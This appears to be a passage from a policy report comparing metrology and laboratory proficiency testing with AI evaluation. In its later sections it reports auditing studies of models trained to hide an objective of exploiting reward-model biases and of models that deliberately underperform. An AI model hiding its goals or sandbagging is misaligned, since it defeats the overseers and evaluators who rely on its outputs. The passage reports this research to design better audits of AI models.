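Meanwhile the institutes kept looking for the error. In *To address lack of agreement between current realisations of the kilogram* (2023), the CCM asked them to investigate their differences directly. Stock, Conceição and colleagues report in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (2026) that the PTB found a fault in its own work. It had overestimated the background in an X-ray measurement and so underestimated the oxygen in the surface layers of its silicon spheres. The correction added about 15 µg to its results. In the 2024 comparison, the gap between the PTB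 and the NRC fell to 28 µg, and the full set of results passed the consistency test with a χ² of 5.5 against a limit of 16.9. The PTB still gets slightly different results from its two travelling standards, and attempts to find out why in 2023 and 2024 were inconclusive.

The PTB concluded that the same fault had affected its results in 2019 and 2021, yet both reference values went into the 2026 average uncorrected. If the full 15 µg applies to both, correcting them would move the average from −14.9 µg to about −12 µg, by a rough calculation. This matches the official value only by coincidence, because the cap is unrelated to the PTB's mistake.

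The CCM has set conditions for ending the consensus value:

- At least five experiments with standard uncertainties of 40 µg or better must agree with the reference value, and their results must be consistent across two successive comparisons.
- At least three of those experiments must have uncertainties of 20 µg or better.
- The experiments must include two independent methods.
- The consensus value must be within 5 µg of the latest reference value.

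The 2019 and 2021 comparisons did not meet the conditions. The next comparison is due in 2027, and if the results still agree, institutes will probably be able to start using their own realisations.

Independent methods matter because the silicon experiments all depend on one Italian institute's measurement of the spacing between atoms in the crystal. At the CCM's 2025 meeting, Stuart Davidson, who chairs its task group, called this a potential single point of failure. If the measurement is wrong, every silicon sphere will give a mass that is wrong in the same direction, and the institutes using them will still agree. Only a comparison with the Kibble balances could expose the error. Taiwan's institute depends even more on others, because it measures the surface layers of its sphere but takes the volume and other properties from the PTB. Agreement between the two would therefore be weak evidence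 that either is right.

### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, G, sets the strength of gravity in Newton's law. It is hard to measure because gravity between laboratory-sized objects is extremely weak. CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, bases its value of G on 16 measurements that conflict badly. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, calculates a χ² of 195.7 for them, when about 15 would be normal. The Birge ratio, which compares the scatter of the measurements with what their stated uncertainties predict, is 3.6 when it should be about 1. Leaving out the BIPM's measurement reduces the ratio only to 3.1, so excluding that one result would not resolve the conflict.

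CODATA multiplies every uncertainty in the measurements of the gravitational constant by 3.9, just enough to bring each measurement within two standard uncertainties of the recommended value. It kept the same 16 measurements and factor in its 2022 revision. Its recommended value is 6.67430 ± 0.00015, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². Physicists can use this number, but the factor of 3.9 does not explain why the measurements conflict. A working group of the international physics union, IUPAP (2025), reviewed more than 40 years of results and could not tie the errors to any particular method.

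Another approach is to repeat one experiment as exactly as possible. The BIPM's torsion balance went to NIST in 2016. *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G. Four metal cylinders hang from a thin ribbon inside a ring of four larger ones, whose gravitational pull twists the ribbon. The team measured the force both from the angle of the twist (free mode) and from the voltage needed to stop the ribbon twisting (servo mode). It also repeated the experiment with sapphire masses in place of copper ones.

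Stephan Schlamminger, who led the work, worried that he might unconsciously steer the result towards the BIPM's. So a colleague altered the recorded weights of some of the masses by a secret number and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger almost opened the envelope in 2022, but realised the team had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024, and the team spent almost two more years on the analysis.

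In April 2026 NIST announced a value of 6.67387, which is 0.0235% below the BIPM's. An abstract in NIST's repository gives 6.67366 ± 0.00020, probably from an earlier draft. With either value, the gap is several times what the stated uncertainties allow. A design flaw that affected both runs equally could have biased both results, but it can't explain the gap. Something must have differed between the runs, and nobody has identified it yet.

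NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical. They are close by everyday standards, but not by the standards of the experiment.

| Masses and mode | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) | Standard uncertainty, parts per million |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, servo | 6.673642 | 23 |
| Copper, free | 6.674021 | 30 |
| Sapphire, servo | 6.672637 | 38 |
| Sapphire, free | 6.673636 | 94 |

The two servo results differ by about 150 parts per million. Kumar finds that the four results scatter nearly three times as widely as they should, after allowing for the errors they share. The free mode gave a slightly larger twisting force than the servo mode every time, and the excess was about the same for copper as for sapphire. A calibration fault would probably have produced an excess that grew with the force. A constant excess suggests a small stray force in one of the modes, which would distort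 the sapphire results more because the gravitational pull on sapphire is weaker. Kumar's analysis does not correct the value of G, but it gives the next experiment a possible cause to test.

Kumar also shows how easily a large enough uncertainty can hide a conflict. NIST's results disagree sharply with the older measurements when judged by the stated uncertainties. The disagreement disappears (p = 0.38) if Kumar multiplies all the uncertainties by about three, including NIST's, but remains (p < 0.000001) if NIST's are left unchanged.

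### Could AI evaluators agree on a consensus score?

Evaluators could copy the kilogram arrangement by testing a model separately, publishing their results, and using an agreed score with a generous uncertainty while they look for the cause of their differences. This could work for tracking progress or comparing models, where people mostly need everyone to use the same number. It would help much less with a safety threshold. In the earlier dispute between 62% and 48%, an agreed score of 55% ± 10 would still straddle the 50% threshold, so the developer could still argue that it need not add safeguards.

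The metrology institutes also have advantages that AI evaluators lack. No institute makes money from the kilogram having a particular value, so the PTB could report its own mistake without losing sales. An AI developer may have to delay a product if a new result moves its model above a threshold. Government AI institutes are the closest counterpart to the metrology institutes, although the American one has a mandate to assess foreign competition. The metrologists also have more time than AI evaluators, because a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. They found the disagreement over the kilogram in 2017 and will still be checking it in 2027, and one repeat measurement of G took ten years.

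AI evaluators could adopt some of these methods with little effort. A colleague could hide which model produced which answers until the scoring is final, much as NIST sealed its secret number. Evaluators could also follow the CCM and require agreement between independent methods before they trust a consensus. Otherwise they might all share the same error, as medical laboratories have when a consensus value hid a bias common to their methods. The joint tests by Singapore and Korea used separate harnesses but the same AI judge. A third institute using that judge would add little evidence about whether the judge was right, but human scorers who hadn't seen its verdicts could check it directly.

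## Can proficiency testing show which evaluators to trust?

In proficiency testing, an organiser sends laboratories samples for which it already has an answer, then grades their results. A laboratory that keeps getting the answers right has shown that it can do that kind of measurement. AI evaluators could use something similar, because none of them ranks above the others and the government institutes' joint tests did not grade the participants.

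### How a round works

A proficiency testing round is an interlaboratory comparison in which the organiser grades the participants. ISO/IEC 17043 covers the organiser's competence, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics. The samples are blind, meaning that participants don't know the answer, but participants usually know they are being tested and can try harder than usual.

The organiser converts each result into a z-score:

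z = (x − x_pt) / σ_pt

Here x is the laboratory's result, x_pt is the assigned value and σ_pt is the standard deviation for proficiency, which reflects how much error the organiser considers tolerable. A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. A score above 2 or below −2 is a warning, and the laboratory needs to act if the score reaches 3 or −3.

Suppose the sample is blood serum with an assigned potassium value of 4.00 mmol/L, and σ_pt is 0.10 mmol/L. A laboratory that reports 4.26 has a z-score of 2.6, which is a warning. An unbiased laboratory whose random errors had this standard deviation would get a z-score beyond 2 about once in 22 samples, but beyond 3 only about once in 370. One warning is therefore weak evidence of a fault, while a score of 3 is hard to attribute to chance.

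The z-score doesn't include the laboratory's stated uncertainty, so a laboratory can't pass by stating a very large one, as it can with the E_n score. But the grade depends heavily on σ_pt. An organiser can base σ_pt on what users need, such as the error a doctor can tolerate. If the organiser bases it on the spread of the results instead, laboratories are graded relative to one another, and aGroup of careless laboratories will get a wide tolerance.

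The assigned value also has an uncertainty. ISO 13528 lets the organiser ignore this uncertainty if it is less than 0.3 × σ_pt, because including it would widen the tolerance by at most 4%.

After a z-score of 3 or more, the laboratory should look for the cause and correct it. Organisers often treat warnings in two successive rounds the same way. A laboratory that thinks its grade is wrong, perhaps because the sample arrived damaged, can appeal. ISO/IEC 17043 requires the organiser to have a procedure for such appeals, but they go to the same organisation that set the answer. Neither standard sets a penalty for failing, so any consequences depend on a regulator, an accreditation body or the laboratory's customers.

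### The American system for medical laboratories

In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require laboratories that do anything beyond simple tests on patients' samples to take part in proficiency testing. Non-profit organisations and government bodies run the programmes and grade the results. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) approves the programmes, and one of its agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), punishes laboratories that fail.

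The current rules, in the eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, include a revision that programmes have applied since January 2025. It tightened many limits, including the permitted error for potassium, which fell from 0.5 to 0.3 mmol/L on either side of the target. Because these limits are fixed, the laboratory that reported 4.26 would pass despite its warning z-score.

For most substances, at least 80% of a laboratory's results in each round must be acceptable, which means four in a round of five samples. Compatibility testing, which checks that blood is safe to transfuse to a particular patient, requires 100%. A laboratory that misses the deadline scores zero.

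For measured quantities, the target can be the average of all participants after the programme removes outliers, or the average from a reference method. If no reference method is available, it can be the average of laboratories that use similar instruments. In bacteriology, where laboratories name an organism, the correct answer is one that at least 80% of ten or more "referee laboratories", or at least 80% of all participants, agree on. If neither group reaches 80%, the programme can leave the sample ungraded. The programme chooses referee laboratories that comply with the rules and have passed every round for at least a year. They help set the answer key but don't decide between two laboratories that disagree.

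A laboratory that fails one round must retrain its staff, get any technical help it needs and document what it did. If it fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, CMS can impose sanctions. For a first offence, CMS may order only training or technical assistance, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory can't show that it has dealt with the problem, or it has a poor record. In other cases, CMS can fine the laboratory, suspend or revoke its certificate, or stop its payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. A laboratory that loses its certification for a test this way must wait at least six months and pass two rounds in a row to get it back.

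The system rarely fails a good laboratory, but it is slow to catch a bad one. A laboratory that gets one result in five wrong, at random, will still get at least four out of five right in 74% of rounds, and its chance of failing at least two of the year's three rounds is only about 17%. It therefore takes several years of passes to rule out a poor laboratory. A laboratory that gets one result in fifty wrong will fail about one round in 260.

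### Appealing against a sanction

A laboratory that disputes a grade has to start with the programme, which must have a process for resolving technical and scientific problems. It can go before a judge only if CMS imposes a sanction. A 2022 decision published by HHS confirms that the laboratory can then have a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works within the department but separately from CMS. The judge's decision is final unless one side asks the Departmental Appeals Board within 60 days to review it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). After that review, the laboratory can petition a federal court of appeals (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

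In an older case, the HHS Departmental Appeals Board described the limits of this route. The Board asks whether substantial evidence supports the judge's findings of fact and whether the judge got the law right. A laboratory can't appeal the size of a fine, the choice among the lesser sanctions or a finding that patients are in immediate danger. This route doesn't require anyone to measure the sample again.

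### Test samples that get special treatment

The American rules try to make laboratories treat test samples like patients' samples. The usual staff must test them by the usual method and the usual number of times. Laboratories may not discuss the results with each other before the deadline. The person who does the test and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that the samples were handled routinely.

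A laboratory can have an almost perfect proficiency testing record while giving many patients unacceptable results if it measures test samples more times than patients' samples. Suppose its potassium measurements are correct on average but have a random error of 0.2 mmol/L. If it measures each patient's sample once, about 13% of the results will be off by more than the permitted 0.3 mmol/L. If it measures a test sample four times and reports the average, the random error halves and the chance of exceeding the limit falls to about 0.3%.

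A laboratory can also send its test samples to a better laboratory. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Laboratorio Concordia Lugaro, DAB CR5976* (2021) concerns a laboratory in Puerto Rico where an inspector found in March 2019 that there were no records of proficiency testing since the start of 2017. According to the inspector, the director said that another laboratory, which the same person also directed, had been testing the samples. The director later admitted to one referral, in May 2018, and said that a health official had allowed it because Hurricane Maria had knocked out the power. But the laboratory had also reported results in October 2018 for samples that the testing programme never sent because the laboratory hadn't paid its bill.

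The judge upheld the loss of the laboratory's certificate and Medicare payments, along with a $16,000 fine, or $2,000 for each of eight violations. It made no difference whether the director sincerely believed the referral was allowed, because the laboratory had knowingly sent the samples away. The laboratory's appeal did win it a hearing. The judge had first ruled against it without one, and the Board sent the case back because some of the facts were in dispute. After the hearing, the judge reached the same result.

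The penalties used to be less flexible. Until July 2014, a laboratory that deliberately sent a test sample away automatically lost its certificate, and its owner or operator faced a two-year ban. Three levels of sanction then replaced the automatic penalty, according to HCCA (2014), an association for compliance staff in health care. Under an HHS memo, only repeat offenders and laboratories that report another laboratory's results as their own face the harshest level, and they still lose their certificates for at least a year.

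### A group that shares the same error

When a programme compares a laboratory only with others that use similar instruments, it can pass all of them even if they are all wrong. Suppose the potassium sample contains 4.00 mmol/L, but one manufacturer's instrument reads 0.40 too high. The average for laboratories using it will be about 4.40. A laboratory that reports 4.45 will pass because it is within 0.30 of that average, the limit, although its true error is 0.45. A laboratory that has corrected for the fault might report 4.05, which is nearly right, and fail because it is 0.35 below the average.

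Organisers grade this way to avoid unfairly blaming laboratories for the effects of sample processing. The processing that makes a sample stable enough to post can also make it behave differently from fresh blood in some instruments (a failure of commutability). The drawback is that the grade shows only whether a laboratory operates its instrument as well as other users do.

AI evaluators would have the same problem if they shared an AI judge as lenient as the one in the Japanese part of the joint tests. If ten evaluators used that judge and an organiser graded them against their own average, they would all pass. An eleventh evaluator that paid people to read the answers might fail.

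### Easy samples

Consensus grading also tends to remove the most informative samples. If 75% of participants identify a bacterium correctly and the referee laboratories are similarly divided, the programme can't use the sample for grading. Yet a sample that a quarter of laboratories get wrong distinguishes them better than one that everyone gets right. The rules counter this by requiring at least a quarter of bacteriology samples to be mixtures, in which the laboratory must pick out the dangerous organism from harmless ones or report everything present. They also require the contents to vary over time. Even so, a laboratory can build a record of passes on fairly routine samples, and a hospital would be unwise to rely on that record for an unusual infection.

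Tests of AI evaluators could easily be too simple as well. *AuditBench* (2026) compares methods for uncovering hidden behaviour in AI models, using models that researchers trained to have it. It warns that models that confess when asked are trivial to detect and a poor substitute for models that conceal their behaviour. An evaluator could pass a test made up of confessing models by asking each one a direct question.

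### Why AI evaluators need a sample with a known answer

AI evaluators disagree too much for an organiser to grade them against their own average. The four hypothetical AI laboratories from earlier had scores of 46%, 51%, 59% and 64%, which average 55%. If the organiser takes σ_pt from their spread of 8 points, all four have z-scores within ±1.2 and pass. If the organiser instead sets σ_pt to 3 points, because users need results accurate to about that much, the laboratories with 46% and 64% have z-scores of −3 and 3 and fail.

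The average is also too uncertain to use with either tolerance. Because it comes from four widely differing results, its standard uncertainty is about 4 points. Under ISO 13528, that uncertainty should be below 0.9 points for a σ_pt of 3 points, which would take about 80 laboratories if their results differed this much. The AI Office's workshop on evaluators in July 2026 brought together only 19 organisations.

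The organiser therefore needs a model with properties it knows in advance, and it can get one by training a model to have a hidden behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes an exercise of this kind that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal workings and searching its training data.

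*AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That is encouraging, but with so few teams, the result is compatible with a general success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The Google DeepMind report adds that success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Because only one team lacked the samples, nobody can tell how much of its failure was due to access and how much to skill.

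Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran another exercise, with models that deliberately underperformed. *AuditBench* reports that black-box access, which lets a team send prompts and read the answers but not look inside the model, was not enough to identify them. Most outside evaluators have no more access than this. If every participant in a black-box exam fails, the organiser learns something useful about that kind of access but not which evaluator is best.

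A fair exam would therefore give every participant the same access, and the certificate should state what that access was. An evaluator that passed with access to the training data has not shown that it could do the same work through a public interface alone.

### Designing the exam

The exam would also need models with no hidden problem. Otherwise an evaluator could pass by reporting one every time. Suppose about half the models are clean and the evaluator only has to identify them. With five models and a pass mark of 80%, an evaluator that tossed a coin for each would pass 19% of the time. With ten models the chance falls to about 5%, and with twenty to 0.6%. Passing by guesswork becomes much harder if the evaluator also has to describe the behaviour, but then somebody has to judge whether a partly correct description counts.

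The answer key could be wrong too. Training a model to have one hidden behaviour may give it others that the organiser didn't intend, and an evaluator that found one of those would lose marks for a correct finding. So the organiser would need to let participants appeal, and somebody other than the people who trained the model should hear the appeals. The organiser would also need new models for each round, because participants could look up behaviours that had already been published. A planted behaviour may also be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

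Evaluators, like medical laboratories, would be tempted to give the exam special treatment. They could assign their best researchers to it or use ten times their usual number of tokens. A signed statement that the work was routine would help a little. It would be better for a developer to include the exam model in an ordinary contract, so that the evaluator didn't know it was an exam. This would need the developer's cooperation, and probably the evaluator's advance agreement that it might happen.

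Exams on capability scores would be simpler in some ways. The organiser could distribute an open-weight model, which can't change during the round, along with a fixed set of tasks. The international network's guide for outside testers, which UK AISI introduced, covers run settings and scoring criteria, so it could be a starting point for a common protocol. But if the protocol fixes everything, the exam tests only whether evaluators can follow instructions. To test whether an evaluator can draw out a model's strongest performance, the organiser has to let the evaluator choose the harness and know independently what the model can do. The organiser could do both with a model trained to hide an ability that had already been measured.

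Some institutions couldn't take part in such an exam. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked at who did what in the international joint tests in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Kenya's institute annotated data in one exercise and designed tasks in a later one, but no record shows it running a model. An exam can grade only evaluators that have the computing power and access to carry out a whole evaluation, so it might have to include free computing time.

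### How the EU plans to qualify evaluators

The EU has begun to decide who counts as a competent evaluator, focusing so far on qualifications and independence. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the Code as asking for "adequately qualified" outside evaluators. A summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that these evaluators need relevant technical expertise from academic or professional work and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. These requirements leave plenty of room to dispute whether a particular evaluator is competent.

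In June 2026 the AI Office invited experts to help it write more detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked for people who had carried out high-quality evaluations or published influential work on the subject. The AI Office presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July and published a report in October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office wants a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field in which a model might be dangerous, be good at evaluation, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts mostly responded positively, but raised concerns and asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. The AI Office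 says its views may change.

The Commission's summary doesn't mention a practical exam. A score based on experience is much easier to introduce, since it needs no specially trained models. It may be enough to exclude plainly unsuitable organisations, but it can't show whether an experienced evaluator would find something a model was trained to hide.

Information about evaluators' experience has also been scarce. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems published between 2023 and early 2025. Twelve gave some detail about the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. The reports averaged 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid, and the seven from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes all scored zero. The researchers scored only what the reports disclosed,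 so a careful, independent evaluator could still have scored zero.

Evaluators have since asked for stricter conditions. More than a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside a developer. The signatories say that developers should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. They also ask developers to bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff, which would at least make those disputes public.

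The AI Office will return to the subject at a workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for the workshop asks whether there should be public qualification tiers for embedded evaluators and who could grade them, with the AI Office as one candidate. It also asks how to count experience that evaluators can't discuss because of confidentiality agreements. An exam would help with this because evaluators could take it without revealing anything about their clients. A think tank called interface has separately proposed an accreditation scheme for the AI Office's network of evaluators.

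The requirements discussed in July apply to evaluators that developers hire. They don't cover the AI Act's scientific panel or the independent experts the Commission can appoint to test a model. These two groups are the most likely to examine a model after a dispute reaches the regulator.

### Two qualified evaluators can still disagree

Proficiency testing assesses an evaluator's competence, but a competent evaluator can still get a particular result wrong. If the evaluator and the developer in the network example had both passed a demanding exam, their counts of 12 and 5 would still conflict, and each could be correct for the token budget used.

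Even if the evaluator and the developer had run the same test under the same conditions, their track records would not settle a dispute over the result. Suppose the evaluator gets 5% of tests wrong and the developer 10%, their errors are independent, and exactly one of them is right this time. The probability that the evaluator is right is (0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90), or about 68%, so there is almost a one-in-three chance that the party with the better record made the mistake. Someone who has the logs and can rerun the test shouldn't decide the dispute on those odds.

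Proficiency testing records are more useful for choosing who should rerun a disputed evaluation. American testing programmes already choose their referee laboratories partly by their record of passing proficiency tests. An adjudicator could keep a similar list of AI evaluators, showing which kinds of test each had passed and with what access. Both sides could agree to the list before they had a result to dispute.

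## What does a reference method settle, and who decides when it is disputed?

An adjudicator with a list of proven evaluators still needs a way to find the right answer to a disputed test. Clinical chemists use reference methods, which are procedures studied so thoroughly that the field judges routine methods against them. A reference method can show which of two hospital analysers is reading a blood sample correctly, but it can't make doctors adopt its numbers, and many didn't adopt them for a common diabetes blood test.

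### From a definition to a hospital analyser

Reference methods are usually too slow and expensive for everyday use, so a hospital analyser depends on a *traceability chain*, a series of calibrations that links its readings to the reference method. The international standard ISO 17511 specifies how manufacturers of medical tests should build and document these chains.

The diabetes test measures HbA1c, which is haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) with glucose attached. Its level reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. The IFCC, the international federation of clinical chemists, built a full chain for it. *International Federation of Clinical Chemistry (IFCC) Standardization of HbA1c*, published by NGSP, the American programme for standardising the test, describes that chain.

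1. The IFCC defined the measurand as haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached at one particular place, the first amino acid of the protein's beta chain.
2. Chemists purified HbA1c and ordinary haemoglobin and mixed them in known proportions. These mixtures are the primary reference material.
3. Reference laboratories use the mixtures to calibrate the reference method. An enzyme cuts off the end of the beta chain, and the laboratory then compares the amount of fragments with and without glucose.
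4. The laboratories use this method to assign values to pools of whole blood.
5. Manufacturers calibrate their tests against the pools.
6. The hospital's analyser, calibrated by the manufacturer, measures the patient's blood.

The values at the top of the chain come from weighing pure ingredients, so they don't depend on what most laboratories report. Each later step adds uncertainty.

The reference laboratories also check each other. *The IFCC Reference Measurement System for HbA1c* (Weykamp, John and colleagues, 2008) describes a network of 14 laboratories that compare results twice a year. A new laboratory must pass two rounds in a row to join, and a member that fails or misses two in a row loses its place. Of 105 sets of results due between 2003 and 2006, 95 passed, 5 failed and 5 never arrived. The network also rejected one of ten batches of reference mixtures because the measured value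 differed from the weighed value by 3.6 units, and the limit was 1.2.

Even a laboratory in this network isn't accurate enough to set target values alone. Weykamp and colleagues estimate that the error (as a coefficient of variation) could reach 3% for one laboratory but no more than 0.9% for the whole network, so they recommend that the network assign the values.

Many tests have shorter chains. ISO 17511 allows a chain to end at an agreed material, as with the clotting protein Factor VIII, or even at a manufacturer's in-house procedure. Results can then be consistent without anyone knowing how close they are to a true value.

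### Who approves a reference method

The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM) keeps the international list of reference methods. The CIPM, the IFCC and ILAC (the international association of accreditation bodies) founded it in 2002, and the BIPM publishes its database. A laboratory or institute nominates a method, and a team of specialists checks the evidence against an ISO standard for reference methods. The committee has similar procedures for reference materials and for laboratories that offer reference measurements.

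The reviewers judge documents and data and don't normally repeat the measurements. The committee can list several methods for the same substance, and it doesn't rule on disputed results from patients. Manufacturers can therefore use the listings to find methods that are good enough for the top of a chain, but the listings don't settle what a hospital should report.

European law gives the list much of its force. A 1998 directive required manufacturers to trace the values of their calibrators to a higher-order reference method or material where one existed, and the 2017 regulation that replaced it has a similar rule. According to NGSP, this means HbA1c tests sold in Europe must be traceable to the IFCC's method. An American manufacturer that sells in Europe must comply too, whatever units its customers at home prefer.

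### Two scales for one blood test

In 1993 the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large American study, showed that intensive control of blood sugar greatly reduced damage to patients' eyes, kidneys and nerves. Its researchers tracked control by measuring HbA1c with one laboratory method. Doctors wanted to compare their patients with those in the trial, so the NGSP (National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program) made that method the standard for American laboratories from 1996.

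Sweden and Japan set up their own schemes. Hanas and John (2010) explain in *2010 Consensus Statement on the Worldwide Standardization of the Hemoglobin A1c Measurement* that neither these nor the American scheme had a primary reference material. Each country had picked a method or a set of calibrators and aligned its laboratories to it. Laboratories in one country could therefore agree with one another but disagree with those abroad. By the conversions in Weykamp and colleagues, the same blood could read 7.0% in the United States, 6.6% in Japan and 6.1% in Sweden.

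The IFCC approved its reference method in 2001. It counts only the molecule in the definition, while the older methods also pick up other substances, so its numbers are lower. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives the gap as 1.5 to 2 percentage points, and an equation that links the two scales:

NGSP (%) = 0.09148 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.152

The IFCC's unit, mmol/mol, is the number of HbA1c molecules per thousand molecules of haemoglobin. A result of 53 mmol/mol is therefore 5.3% when written as a percentage, but the equation converts it to 4.85 + 2.15, or 7.0%, on the NGSP scale. By the same equation, the gap between the two percentages is about 1.9 points at an NGSP value of 5% and only 1.2 points at 12%, so subtracting a fixed amount would not convert one scale into the other.

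Doctors' main objection was that the lower numbers could harm patients. Many people with diabetes know their HbA1c and aim for less than 7%. A result of 7.0% would become 5.3% on the new scale, which would look like the result of someone without diabetes, and the patient might relax. Hanas and John cite an earlier warning that lower percentages could worsen some patients' blood sugar control. The IFCC responded by recommending mmol/mol, because nobody would mistake 53 for a percentage on the old scale.

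### A consensus, and then different numbers

In 2007 the American Diabetes Association, the European Association for the Study of Diabetes, the International Diabetes Federation and the IFCC signed a consensus statement. According to Endocrine Today's *Consensus statement on HbA1c measurement issued* (2007), they accepted the IFCC's system as the only valid foundation for standardising the HbA1c test. They also agreed that laboratories everywhere should report both mmol/mol and NGSP percentages, calculated with the equation.

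The signatories also wanted to add a third number, an estimate of the patient's average blood glucose, depending on the results of a study still under way. The study followed 507 people and found that HbA1c was closely related to average glucose, with an HbA1c of 7% corresponding to an average of 154 mg/dL. At a second meeting in 2009, the four organisations and a society for childhood diabetes left the estimate out of their agreement because researchers had not studied all population groups adequately, though some American laboratories still report it.

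Countries then went their own ways on the units.

| Country | Main unit for HbA1c |
|---|---|
| United States | NGSP percentage |
| China | NGSP percentage in common use, with mmol/mol as the international unit |
| Japan | NGSP percentage, which replaced the Japanese scale |
| Sweden | mmol/mol, which replaced the Swedish scale |
| United Kingdom | mmol/mol, the clinical standard since June 2011 |
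| New Zealand | mmol/mol only, since October 2011 |

The Chinese entry follows *Clinical application guidelines for blood glucose monitoring in China (2022 edition)*, and the British date comes from *Measurement of HbA1c in multicentre diabetes trials*. New Zealand reported both units for two years before dropping the percentage, according to Florkowski (2013) in *Implementation of the HbA1c IFCC unit from the laboratory to the consumer*.

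In *Reporting HbA1c*, three specialists debate which unit to use. Ian Young favours mmol/mol, partly because an HbA1c percentage looks confusingly like a glucose reading in countries that measure glucose in mmol/L. He also says that patients' glucose control does not suffer if they and their doctors are properly taught about the change. David Sacks and Verena Gounden prefer to keep the percentage. They point out that the major trials used it, that changing software and retraining a whole country costs money, and that no study has shown better outcomes with mmol/mol.

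Sacks and Gounden have the stronger argument for a country that already uses percentages well. Changing the unit doesn't improve accuracy once the equation links the two scales, and money spent on new units can't go towards better testing. But their argument depends on the IFCC's work, because the reference method shows whether the percentage scale is drifting. Weykamp and colleagues checked for drift by recalculating the relationship between the scales over 12 rounds. The American value for 53 mmol/mol stayed at 7.00%, while the Japanese value fell by about 0.03 percentage points a year, a small but statistically significant change.

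The better-defined IFCC method was therefore adopted for calibration, but only partly for reporting results to patients. Even for calibration, its adoption was incomplete. The 2007 signatories called the IFCC system the only valid anchor, but NGSP describes the IFCC network as a "secondary anchor" for its own scale and kept its certification process unchanged. Sofronescu, in *Navigating hemoglobin A1C measurements for diabetes care*, estimates that about 99% of American clinical laboratories use NGSP-certified methods. Researchers can have reason to choose the IFCC value instead. *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* uses it because a model of how glucose attaches to haemoglobin requires a strictly defined molecule.

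A reference method doesn't set the threshold for a diagnosis either. The American Diabetes Association's threshold for diabetes is 6.5%, or 48 mmol/mol, while New Zealand adopted 50 mmol/mol. A patient with a confirmed result of 49 would have diabetes by the American threshold but not by New Zealand's, however accurate the measurement.

An accurate result can also mislead. Some blood disorders shorten the life of red cells, which gives glucose less time to attach, so a patient's HbA1c can be low even when their blood sugar is high. Patients with sickle cell disease have no normal adult haemoglobin and therefore no HbA1c. Doctors need a different test for both groups of patients.

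Differences between laboratories have shrunk but not disappeared. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* describes a European trial that sent the same samples to 2,166 laboratories in 17 countries. The laboratories' average bias was low, but individual laboratories still varied, and some methods did better than others. A reference method helps most with errors shared by everyone who uses a method, and it can't stop one laboratory from running its analyser badly.

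### Vitamin D and the average of everyone's results

For years, vitamin D laboratories graded themselves against their own average. To judge whether a patient has enough vitamin D, they measure 25-hydroxyvitamin D, the main form in the blood. Many use immunoassays, which rely on antibodies that bind to it. *Concerning the vitamin D reference range* explains that these tests disagree because the antibodies also bind to related molecules, some tests miss the form called D2, and a protein in the blood competes with the antibodies.

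The Vitamin D External Quality Assessment Scheme (DEQAS) started in London in 1989, according to the review *Vitamin D*. It sent laboratories serum samples and compared their results with the all-laboratory trimmed mean, the average after the organiser removes outliers. This target's weakness is that it depends on which tests are popular.

Suppose a sample contains 50 nmol/L. Half the laboratories use a test that reads 45 and half use one that reads 52, so the average is 48.5. A laboratory that correctly reports 50 looks 3% too high compared with that average. If the first test becomes cheaper and its share grows to 80%, the average falls to 46.4, and the same laboratory looks 8% too high with the same result on the same sample.

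In 2010 the US National Institutes of Health set up a programme to standardise vitamin D measurement. It worked with NIST, Ghent University and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which developed reference methods and materials. DEQAS began using target values from NIST's reference method in 2013, and the CDC has since taken over assigning them. *Analytical Performance Specifications for 25-Hydroxyvitamin D Examinations* gives an average uncertainty of 1.3% for the targets in one round in 2020, compared with 16.3% for a routine immunoassay at a Belgian hospital. When the two disagree widely, the routine test is much more likely to be wrong.

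The new targets could reveal errors that most laboratories shared. *Comprehensive Comparison of Three Automated 25-Hydroxyvitamin D Immunoassays* (2026) tested three immunoassays and a more exact mass spectrometry method against the DEQAS targets. DiaSorin's and Beckman Coulter's immunoassays mostly read low, while Roche's sometimes read high and sometimes low. The mass spectrometry method, which the researchers used as their own standard for judging the immunoassays, also mostly read low. Without an outside target, the researchers would have underestimated how low some of the immunoassays read.

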